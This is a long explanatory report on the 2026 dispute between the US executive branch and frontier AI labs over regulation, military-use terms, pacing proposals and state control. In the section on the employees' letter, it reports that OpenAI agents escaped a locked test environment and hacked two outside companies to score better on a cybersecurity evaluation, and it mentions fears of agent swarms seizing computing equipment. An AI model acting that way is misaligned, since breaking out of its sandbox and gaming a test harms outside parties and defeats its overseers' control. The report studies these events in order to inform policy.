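# The US executive branch and the frontier AI labs: the dispute over regulation and the prospect of state control

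## Who the parties are and what degrees of state control exist

Frontier AI labs are the few companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. In the United States, private investors own them. During 2026, the labs and the federal government were in dispute over regulation and state control. Several labs asked for binding rules, which President Donald Trump's administration declined to write. Over the same months, the administration barred one lab from military work, held back two of that lab's models and raised the idea of a public shareholding in the industry. By early December, the companies had signed a voluntary accord with the White House, two federal courts had ruled in opposite ways on the military ban under different statutes, and control of Congress was about to change.

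### The companies

The five labs that matter most here are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose AI arm is Google DeepMind; Meta; and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. SpaceX now owns xAI, which the press often calls SpaceXAI. Musk has agreed to change the name again, to SpaceXSI, according to TechRadar's *'Yes, we will make that change'*. Nvidia is involved mainly as the seller of the chips.

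The labs do not all want the same thing from Washington. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a government power to halt AI development temporarily. Hours later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI argued for limits on how far AI may surpass people, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, add Google DeepMind to those who asked for strict limits that day. In May, by contrast, Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had both phoned Trump to argue that a 90-day government review of new models would slow American labs against China, according to Buntz (2026) in *Trump’s AI push turns government into reviewer, warfighter supplier and possible shareholder*. Positions have also shifted, as Musk has since backed a call by Amodei for a slower pace.

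Most of the legal record concerns Anthropic. American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. The two sides fell out because Anthropic would not permit the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans.

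### The executive branch

The White House increasingly makes the government's decisions about AI. Its stated aim is to keep the United States ahead of other countries, above all China. On 4 October 2026 Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. Its other leading members are the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office, and it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on risks, opportunities and the federal role.

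In late September Trump signed an order telling agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". For now, the new term covers exactly the same technologies as the old one. Official documents from this period are easy to misread because researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system far beyond human ability.

The Pentagon is the Defense Department, which official papers now call the Department of War. Its secretary, Pete Hegseth, and its chief technology officer, Emil Michael, want models that the armed forces may use for any lawful purpose, with no supplier veto. The department renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Judging by the department's release, as quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026), the office's programmes and contracts continued unchanged.

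The government's unit for testing AI models is part of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration created it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, and since 2026 it has been called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It checks models for dangerous abilities in areas such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons, under voluntary agreements with developers. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

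Former officials told the agency that the White House had also asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. An earlier story from The Information, relayed in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, said three senior CAISSI officials were moving to the White House to work under the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross. Both accounts rely on unnamed officials, but both suggest closer White House control of CAISSI's staff.

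The Energy Department has a smaller part in the public dispute. It owns the national laboratories, which have supercomputers and knowledge of nuclear weapons, and MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* lists it among CAISI's partners for model evaluations. The intelligence agencies are customers of the AI labs. As their head, Clayton oversees the National Intelligence Program and coordinates work across the agencies, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. He therefore represents some of AI's most secretive users while also coordinating federal AI policy.

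### Weights, compute and limits on use

Model weights are the billions of numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the file of weights and enough computers can run the model. Compute means the chips, data centres and electricity needed to train and run models. A usage restriction is a limit that the developer puts on what the model may do for a customer, either by writing it into a contract or by training it into the model's behaviour.

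Each of these is worth little on its own. An agency that obtained the weights of a leading model could not run it without enough chips. Even with the chips, it would need people who understood the training well enough to correct or improve the model. The copy would also become outdated quickly. Amodei says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A government data centre without the weights could run only open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download, or models that the government's own staff managed to train. A contract that lifts every restriction permits any use, but a model trained to refuse certain requests may still refuse them.

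The commercial version of Claude has three kinds of protection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California: training that shapes how the model responds, live monitoring that can sometimes intervene, and a usage policy that customers accept. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, had a much weaker monitor. It recorded risk scores that Anthropic could not see, and it could not block anything. Anthropic's ban on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons was therefore purely contractual. The company had no technical means to enforce it and could not directly see what the military was doing.

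So the Pentagon already had a good deal of practical freedom, but it had no control over Claude's training. The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, considered this important. Its majority accepted that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain military operations even if the company could never touch the model after delivery, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026). Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the judges also took into account the possibility of later updates.

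The same problem applies to the software and data around the model. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins, 2026) gives the example of the Maven Smart System, a command platform that American forces use for targeting. Public money paid for its development, but the data company Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. Toh and Mullins are advocating for more in-house capacity, but the facts of ownership don't depend on their argument.

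### Degrees of control

The state's tools fall into a rough order, from those that leave a company to run itself to those that replace its owners.

General regulation, at the mild end of state control, sets binding rules for every company of a certain kind, such as compulsory audits or a duty to report serious incidents. Federal legislation of this sort has largely stalled, according to Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026). The White House Accord on Super Intelligence resembles such regulation but is voluntary, so a company that breaks it breaks no law. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic promised in the Accord to work with independent auditors and to try to keep their systems from hacking into others, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*.

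The next degree of control is conditions on purchases, which the government sets as a customer by deciding what a contract must contain. A company may refuse and lose the business. The harshest form is supply-chain exclusion, an official finding that a supplier is a security risk, which bars its products from an agency's systems and from contractors' work for that agency.

Control of releases, where officials decide when a new model comes out or who may have it, goes further because it also affects sales to everyone else. How much of this control exists is disputed. A June 2026 order asks developers to voluntarily submit their strongest models up to 30 days before release. But The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (2026) reports that two unnamed people told CNBC the White House now approves the lists of early users. A White House official denied that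 the government approves releases at all. The testing rules would help settle the matter, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reports that the administration finished them in August without releasing them.

Under compelled service, the state orders a company to supply something on terms the company has rejected. The law usually cited for this is the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president put government orders ahead of private ones. Hegseth threatened to use it against Anthropic in February 2026 but chose exclusion instead.

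Under part ownership, the government holds shares in a company, and its degree of control depends on the rights attached to them. Non-voting shares bring in money and perhaps some influence, while a board seat lets the government take part in decisions. Trump said in June that his team would look into a public stake in AI companies. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI firms, payable in stock.

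Takeover, or nationalization, is the far end, where the state acquires ownership or full operating control. No American frontier lab has gone through it.

The order is only rough, because a regulator that can halt training has far more power to stop a company than a shareholder with a tenth of the stock and no vote. Officials can also threaten a severe measure to obtain a mild one. When Hegseth met Anthropic in February, he threatened both exclusion and compulsion to get a contract clause.

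State-run capacity, meaning AI models, compute and staff that the government itself owns or directs, is separate from this scale because it takes nothing away from a company. A government with an adequate model of its own loses less when a company refuses to supply it, so its threats and offers to the labs carry more weight. The model only has to do the jobs the government cannot go without, even if the best commercial system is better.

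### What a president can do alone

A president directs the executive branch, so Trump can set up a task force, tell agencies what to look for in a contract and ask companies for favours. He can also use powers that Congress has already delegated, within their terms. So far, the dispute has involved powers under the Defense Production Act and two supply-chain statutes. Section 3252, a defence law, deals with the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system. Section 4713 is wider because it refers to "any person".

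Imposing new duties on private companies, or a new tax like the one Sanders proposes, requires a statute, and agencies may spend only what Congress has appropriated. This seriously limits ambitious plans such as buying a large shareholding in a lab. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), which gives some idea of what such a shareholding would cost at market prices. A president also cannot seize a business just because he thinks the country needs it, as the Supreme Court held in *Youngstown* in 1952 after President Truman took over the steel mills. Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027 and may well pass AI legislation, but Trump can veto it, and an override takes two thirds of each house.

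Courts review government action after the fact, when someone with a concrete injury sues. They ask whether the statute covers what the official did, whether the agency followed the required steps, and whether the action violates the Constitution. They defer more to the government in national security cases. The D.C. Circuit asked only whether Hegseth's decision under Section 4713 was reasonable, and it resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The California court, which considered Section 3252 and a fuller set of claims, found unlawful retaliation.

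Judicial review is also slow. The California judgment came six months after the ban, and Anthropic's request for a rehearing in Washington was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Informal pressure may never reach a judge, because a company that has agreed to a "voluntary" request has little to sue over.

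### Main events, July 2025 to December 2026

The last entry follows a meeting that CNA (2026) reported from a White House statement.

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon gives Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 9 January 2026 | Hegseth orders an "any lawful use" clause into Pentagon AI contracts | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
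| 27 February 2026 | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 3 March 2026 | Hegseth formally excludes Anthropic under both supply-chain statutes | Steptoe |
| 2 June 2026 | Trump signs the order on voluntary review of new models | Buntz |
| 5 June 2026 | Trump says his team will look into a public stake in AI companies | Buntz |
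| June 2026 | The administration blocks Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models | The Next Web |
| 27 August 2026 | The California court rules for Anthropic under Section 3252 | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California |
| 25 September 2026 | The D.C. Circuit upholds the exclusion under Section 4713 | Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Hindustan Times |
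| 4 October 2026 | Trump announces the Super Intelligence Force | Associated Press |
| 30 November 2026 | The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI call for limits on AI development | The Business Times |
| 3 December 2026 | The Accord's signatories and the White House set deadlines for audits and controls | CNA |

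## What the labs asked government to do, and how the White House answered

Between June and November 2026, the labs' requests to Washington became much more demanding. OpenAI began by asking for a government test that could not stop a release. By the end of November, Amodei was asking Congress for a power to stop a model's training. Trump accepted voluntary testing and some voluntary promises, but he rejected a slowdown, mainly because of China. His administration also tried to stop the states from writing their own AI rules.

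### The June proposals

OpenAI made the summer's first detailed request in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a policy paper of 2 June. It wanted the most capable models to go through a mandatory evaluation before public release. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre (now CAISSI), would run the evaluation once it had enough expertise. CAISI could recommend changes but could not approve or block a release. The developer would make that decision, and would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a statutory deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could go ahead without penalty.

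OpenAI also proposed yearly independent audits, a duty to report serious incidents, and security requirements for unreleased model weights. Private assessors certified by CAISI would periodically check how close a company was to recursive self-improvement, in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. These assessments would cover powerful models that a company uses only internally, which a test before public release would miss.

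Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary for the Institute for Security and Technology, pointed out that the test would have force only if CAISI could keep pace with every release. Given its small budget, the centre might well miss many deadlines. Khan also noted that OpenAI never defined "severe risk", although several of the proposed duties depend on it, and left out the procedure for changing the rules. An agency that revises binding rules normally has to publish a draft, take comments and give reasons. This procedure protects companies from arbitrary demands and makes it harder for them to rewrite the rules in private.

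Eight days after OpenAI's paper, Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposed letting the government block or deter the release of any model that posed a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and fine offenders in proportion to their worldwide revenue. The rules would apply only to models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, and only if the developer earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

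In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay that accompanied the framework, Amodei compared the plan to the work of the Federal Aviation Administration. A qualified third party would test each model, and the government could block a dangerous one from release or order its withdrawal. He would limit this power to four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. He also asked for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions, but the essay's short list of proposals doesn't specify what form this would take.

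Amodei wanted new limits on the government too. He proposed banning fully autonomous weapons inside the United States and ending government purchases of Americans' personal data for bulk analysis. He also suggested that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for autonomous weapons. These ideas overlap with the restrictions Anthropic had refused to drop for the Pentagon, so officials could reasonably see the essay as a continuation of that dispute.

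OpenAI got along better with the White House that week. *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (Farrell, 2026) quotes Altman as writing that Trump's June order on voluntary model review "gets the balance right". OpenAI's main complaint was that the order gave the evaluations to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, instead of to civilian scientists at CAISI.

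### From the employees' letter to "pacing"

In July the discussion moved from testing models to slowing their development. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, while trying to score better on a cybersecurity evaluation. Altman said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development so society could adapt, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

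A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It launched with 1,134 signatures, including those of chief executives and chief scientists, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research. They wanted these tools ready in case a slowdown became necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wrote that society might need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026).

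The letter was therefore a request for preparation, and people could sign it while opposing any slowdown in 2026, which probably helped it attract so many signatories. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, according to thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. Three days later, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the industry should slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably since the summer, and that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had behaved in a way that would be far more dangerous in stronger models. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet's computing equipment and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

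His plan had three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety practices. Banks already have government supervisors who work alongside their staff. Anthropic committed to this step at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
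3. The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, above all China, while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei said some kinds of coordination in the second step were legally difficult and would need government support. For instance, competitors that agree to hold back a product may break antitrust law. He still urged the companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime because legislation takes time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

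Altman agreed the same day and promised to admit evaluators too. On 14 September he welcomed the idea of a federal framework with uniform safety requirements for the most advanced models, and added that pacing did not mean stopping, according to Reporter.gr's *AI-Υπέρ της επιβράδυνσης και ο Άλτμαν*. He said AI could go very badly if people lost control of the future to it, or if one person or company gained too much power.

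### The November proposals

On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed five principles for federal legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejected a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable".

Much of the new proposal applies before a model's public release. Companies would have to assess risks before each new training run, internal use and commercial release, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). Government agencies or licensed private organisations would test the models. After that, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. A lab can gain a great deal by using a model it never sells for AI research, which a rule covering only releases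 would not restrict.

The fifth principle contains the strongest power. The government could block a model's training or deployment, including deployment inside the company, if the model's abilities passed certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards (InfoCom, *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων*, 2026). Amodei wants officials to use this power under a defined administrative process, which would give a company specific grounds to sue if officials skipped a step.

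Anthropic had taken some of these steps on its own, but cautiously. It planned to try waiting 14 days between finishing a model and using it in research on future models, much less than Amodei wants the law to require. It also delayed its next model's pretraining, the longest and most expensive stage of training, by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on security by January, according to UA.News. A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up, which is one argument for requiring such waits by law.

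The checks might not work well. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports most of the principles but thinks a company could satisfy a duty to write risk reports without taking them seriously. He also says the labs have not given embedded evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. A statute could require more access, but someone would still have to decide which secrets an evaluator may see.

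A few hours later, Altman and Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with labs required to prove their safeguards before crossing each new threshold, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a repost of an Axios story. Amodei's limits instead depend on whether safeguards have kept up with abilities. OpenAI's leaders went further in one respect, arguing that even a perfectly aligned system, one with the goals its makers intended, might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding.

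| Request | Who would hold the power | What it would cover | Would it bind? | Procedure or check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's paper, 2 June | CAISI tests, the developer decides | Public release, with periodic assessments of internal use | The test would, the advice would not | A deadline in law and published findings |
| Anthropic's framework, 10 June | The government, after a third-party test | Release and withdrawal | Yes, with fines | Four named risks and protection against favouritism |
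| Employees' letter, 28 July | The US government would support an international effort | The pace of automated AI research | No, it asks for tools to be ready | Left for the international effort to develop |
| OpenAI and Altman, 9 and 14 September | The federal government | Safety of the most advanced models | Yes | Altman favours independent auditors |
| Amodei, 12 September | Companies first, with government support for coordination | Safety practices, training and the pace of progress | Voluntary at first, with a call for governments to require evaluators | Evaluators inside each company |
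| Amodei, 30 November | The government | Training, internal use and release | Yes | A defined administrative process, with outside tests |
| Altman and Brockman, 30 November | Press accounts name no authority | How far AI may surpass people | Press accounts leave this open | Proof of safeguards before each threshold |

### Where the companies disagree

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed in June about the veto, and they still disagree about the states. The other companies' positions are harder to determine because they have published less detail and their leaders' remarks don't always match their lobbying.

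Musk shows the clearest contrast between public statements and lobbying. After phoning Trump in May to oppose the 90-day review, he wrote in September that Amodei was "right" and that he himself had been warning about AI for years, according to the Financial Express article *We must slow the pace*. He could want a slower industry and still distrust a government review, but the supportive post required nothing of xAI, while the review he opposed would have delayed its models.

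Meta employees were among those who signed "Pacing the Frontier", although their chief executive had opposed the review two months earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has leaned towards an international solution. On 30 November he endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact requiring humans always to control AI. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation", Ya Libnan reports.

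Open-weight models also divide the industry. Anthropic did not sign an industry letter in July that celebrated the tradition of learning from and building on existing technology. Three days later it published its own position, according to Willison. Amodei denied that Anthropic had ever sought a ban on open-weight models, but he repeated his warnings about misuse and wanted a crackdown on large-scale distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of someone else's. The dispute matters to the proposals for a veto because a government can order a company to withdraw a model that runs on the company's own servers, but can't recall weights that thousands of people have already downloaded.

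Nvidia's interests conflict with Anthropic's over exports. Amodei wants the US government to block shipments of AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off Chinese users' remote access to data centres. Nvidia, which sells the chips, campaigned in 2025 against the GAIN AI Act, a bill that would have made chip companies offer their products to American buyers before Chinese ones.

### The fight over state laws

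States passed their own AI laws while the federal government debated. California's SB 53 requires developers to disclose how they manage severe risks. New York followed with the RAISE Act, and Illinois added independent verification of key disclosures in SB 315. The administration has wanted for some time a federal law that would override, or pre-empt, such state laws.

In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year freeze on state AI regulation from a budget bill. Trump then issued an executive order on 11 December 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, in which he criticized "a patchwork of 50 different regulatory regimes" that he said was especially hard on startups. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it found too burdensome. States with such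 laws could lose some federal broadband money. Trump also told his advisers to draft a federal law that would pre-empt conflicting state rules, with exceptions for subjects such as child safety.

An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. To get rid of SB 53, the administration would have to win in court, persuade Congress to override it, or put enough financial pressure on California to make the state drop it.

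OpenAI also objects to a patchwork of state laws. *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026), its statement of 15 July, urged states to pass matching laws until there was a national standard, and to leave national security risks to federal experts. OpenAI then wants Congress to pre-empt state laws on frontier safety, but only if a comprehensive federal framework is in place. The order matters, as Khan noted. If Congress cancelled the state laws first, there could be years with neither state rules nor a working federal system, because there are still no agreed methods for measuring some of the risks.

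Anthropic asks for more than OpenAI does. In June it said that Congress should pre-empt state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework. By November Amodei wanted any federal law to be primarily "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. He also wanted companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they had followed every federal rule. These conditions put Anthropic further from the White House than OpenAI is, although OpenAI also differs considerably from the White House, whose order targets state laws before a federal law exists to replace them.

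### Trump's answer

Trump replied to Amodei's September essay within a day, saying that a slowdown was unnecessary and would endanger the American lead over China, according to Reporter.gr. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his shorter version, "Whoever wins AI wins". At about the same time, he said the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. On 29 September, the day six companies signed the voluntary Accord, he vowed never to "stifle" AI. When Amodei published his November plan, David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, dismissed it as "regulatory capture".

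The guardrail remark was partly a boast, but Trump and the labs do want different safeguards. The labs were asking for an agency with written powers and procedures, while Trump prefers to rely on the judgement of the person in office. That judgement can change from one week to the next, and it leaves a company with few grounds for appeal.

The argument about China deserves more weight, but it applies more strongly to some requests than to others. Audits, incident reports and protection for model weights would take up staff time without delaying a model for long. Better security might even help the American lead by making theft harder. A compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days would set American companies back much more, because it would recur with each new generation of models. If every American company had to wait, none would lose ground to another, but Chinese companies could carry on.

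Amodei proposes slowing China as well, through tighter controls on chips and stronger protection against theft and distillation. Whether this would work depends on the size of the American lead and how effective the controls are. Trump and Amodei both want the United States to stay ahead of China, but they disagree about how much of its lead it can safely give up for the sake of caution.

China's reaction suggested that the third step of Amodei's plan would be difficult. Alberto reports that the state-run newspaper Global Times described Amodei's September essay as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Even so, the White House agreed with Beijing that month to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. The administration was evidently willing to talk to China about accidents, but this fell well short of agreeing on a common speed.

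### What happened in Congress

Very little of this had become law by early December. Ya Libnan reported that there were still no new federal laws eleven weeks after Amodei's September essay. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, had released a discussion draft of a Great American AI Act in June. Lehane called the draft a productive step, and OpenAI also reported constructive talks with leaders in both chambers.

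The labs' requests on China were closest to success. Amodei supported three export-control bills, which thezvi identifies as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. According to The Business Times, lawmakers were negotiating over whether to include them in the annual defence bill, which has to pass before the end of 2026. One would require closer tracking of Nvidia's AI chips abroad. None of the three would give the government the power over American labs that Amodei had asked for.

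Democratic victories in the midterms have improved the chances of safety legislation in 2027, although Trump could veto it. For now, state laws such as SB 53 are the main binding rules written specifically for frontier models, and the administration is still trying to remove them.

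## Why an executive might see outside oversight as a loss of its own freedom

Trump's administration wants more influence over the labs and fewer rules for them. These aims can be consistent, because an official who already has a good deal of informal power may have reasons to dislike a law that defines it. Five such reasons appear in officials' statements from 2026. The statements don't prove the officials' motives, and lobbying, personal hostility or a dislike of regulation could explain some of the same behaviour.

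### Two disputes that officials often merge

Anthropic has quarrelled with the administration about two things. As a supplier, it limited by contract what the Pentagon could do with Claude, and nobody votes on the terms of such a contract. It also asked Congress to limit what Anthropic and its competitors could do, a request that elected politicians can accept or reject.

Both sides mix the dispute over regulation with the dispute over the terms on which labs sell to the military. On 14 September, Trump responded to Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's essay on slowing AI by writing that the administration had already stopped people like Amodei from doing bad things. The same day, Vice President JD Vance said that labs "begging the government to regulate them" seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse", according to CBS News' *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from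 tech leaders*. Vance was questioning why the labs want regulation, which has little to do with the terms of military sales. Amodei had also mixed the two subjects in his June essay.

An argument against a lab's contract terms may not work against a safety law. In February Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, objected to Anthropic's contract terms by describing how rules ought to be made: "Congress writes bills, the president signs them, agencies write regulations, and people comply". A lab that asks Congress for a safety law is asking for rules to be made this way, so officials who oppose the law need a different reason.

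### A private veto over lawful decisions

Suppose an agency licenses a model, builds it into its planning software, and its staff come to rely on it. Then a commander wants to use the model for something that the law permits but the supplier's policy forbids. The agency can drop the plan, ask the company for an exception, or break the contract. If the model has been trained to refuse such requests, even breaking the contract may not work. Either way, a private company has influenced a decision that Congress left to public officials, and voters can't remove the company's managers.

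Anthropic's general policies were broad enough to make this a practical worry. They prohibited using Claude to design weapons or to track any person's location without consent, including for "battlefield management applications", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon CTO says it’s ‘not democratic’ for Anthropic to limit military use* (2026). Michael, the Pentagon's CTO, said it was "not democratic" for one company to dictate policies "above and beyond what Congress has passed". He accepted that military AI needs safeguards, and told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon would follow existing law on surveillance and security but would not let suppliers write its operating rules.

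The supplier's veto matters more when the buyer has no alternative, because a restriction could then stop an operation rather than just inconvenience the buyer. Until early 2026, Claude was the only AI model authorised for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026). Michael recalled worrying that the software might fail or refuse a request during a fight. He said it was a "whoa moment" for the Pentagon's leaders when he told Hegseth.

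Toh and Mullins trace this dependence to policies much older than the quarrel with Anthropic. During the Second World War, government planners set prices and wages and allocated scarce materials. From the 1980s, the government increasingly outsourced technology development and lost much of its ability to build and maintain systems. In 2018 Google withdrew from Project Maven, a military AI programme, after thousands of its employees protested. Palantir soon took over the work, but the Pentagon had already learned that a supplier could leave for reasons of conscience, a problem that punishing Anthropic does not remove.

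Anthropic replied that it "understands that the Department of War, not private companies, makes military decisions", SecurityWeek reported. It also said it had never objected to particular operations. On this view, the restrictions were known limits of a product, and the Pentagon accepted them when it signed the contract. This is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic was directing the armed forces, but it is weaker where no other supplier has clearance or where a model's training makes it refuse a task unexpectedly.

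Michael's argument also relies heavily on the word "lawful". Some uses of AI are lawful mainly because Congress has never considered them. A company that declines to help with such a use isn't overruling any vote, but it has no public mandate to settle the question either. Tech Policy Press' *Why Congress Should Step Into the Anthropic-Pentagon Dispute* takes a middle position, in which safeguards built into a model can provide an extra check while decisions on surveillance and autonomous weapons belong to democratic institutions, of which the executive is only one.

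The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein studied an earlier version of this problem in *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018). Technology companies hold much of the data that investigators want, and they can slow the government down by insisting on legal procedure, designing encryption that they can't break themselves, or rallying the public. In 2016, Apple fought a court order to help the FBI unlock an iPhone used by one of the San Bernardino attackers. Rozenshtein saw a benefit in such resistance because it can help judges and legislators check the executive, although the companies have their own interests.

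Anthropic's refusal had a similar effect, since it brought a contract dispute into open court. But Apple was resisting a legal order, while Anthropic was declining to sell a particular service, which businesses are ordinarily free to do. Michael must therefore also assume that frontier AI is so important, and its suppliers so few, that this freedom should not apply. That assumption was more plausible when Claude was the only model with clearance than it will be if several models have it.

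### Procedure in place of discretion

Trump's influence over the labs comes mostly from requests, threats and laws that Congress wrote for other purposes. When the administration banned two Anthropic models for a couple of weeks in June, it had to use export control law because there was no law on AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*.

A safety statute like the one Amodei wants would work differently:

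1. Congress defines the danger that justifies action.
2. An agency collects evidence, gives its reasons and meets deadlines.
3. A company that disagrees asks a judge whether officials followed the rules, and the judge can cancel the decision.

Congress could also require the agency to act when the president would rather not, for instance against a company he favours or is negotiating with. The president would then lose some freedom to leave companies alone, as well as some freedom to restrict them.

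Trump sees little need for any of this. "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" he wrote on 14 September. CBS News noted that it was unclear which rules he meant. The vagueness may help him, because a company that doesn't know how far his power extends has a reason to comply rather than challenge him in court.

The administration's preferred arrangements are easier to change than a statute. Under the Accord, six companies have agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December. They "will aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House can renegotiate these dates in a meeting, and no outsider can sue over them.

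The testing centre, CAISSI, is also open to political direction. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days, and that his replacement resigned after a few months. Some critics fear that closer White House control could lead officials to change or suppress the centre's findings. Others hope it will bring more prominence and money. Both could happen, but a statutory agency whose head had a fixed term and a duty to publish would be harder to silence.

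A president might still gain from a statute. Undefined powers would pass to Trump's successor, who could use them against companies that Trump likes. Powers borrowed from old laws are also vulnerable in court. The California court ruled that Hegseth's use of Section 3252 was unlawful, and a law written for AI would probably survive a challenge more easily. Congress could let officials act at once in an emergency and have judges review the decision afterwards. The appeal of such a law to a president depends partly on how long he expects to be in office, and Trump's term ends in January 2029.

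### Rules built on the labs' own measurements

Officials can't regulate a model sensibly without knowing what it can do. The labs have the compute, the models and many of the people who know how to test them. A government that lacks these must accept the labs' results, or the results of evaluators who depend on the labs for access. If a law requires officials to act on the findings, the labs will have considerable influence over when the state uses its power. The rules may also come to favor the companies that supplied the evidence.

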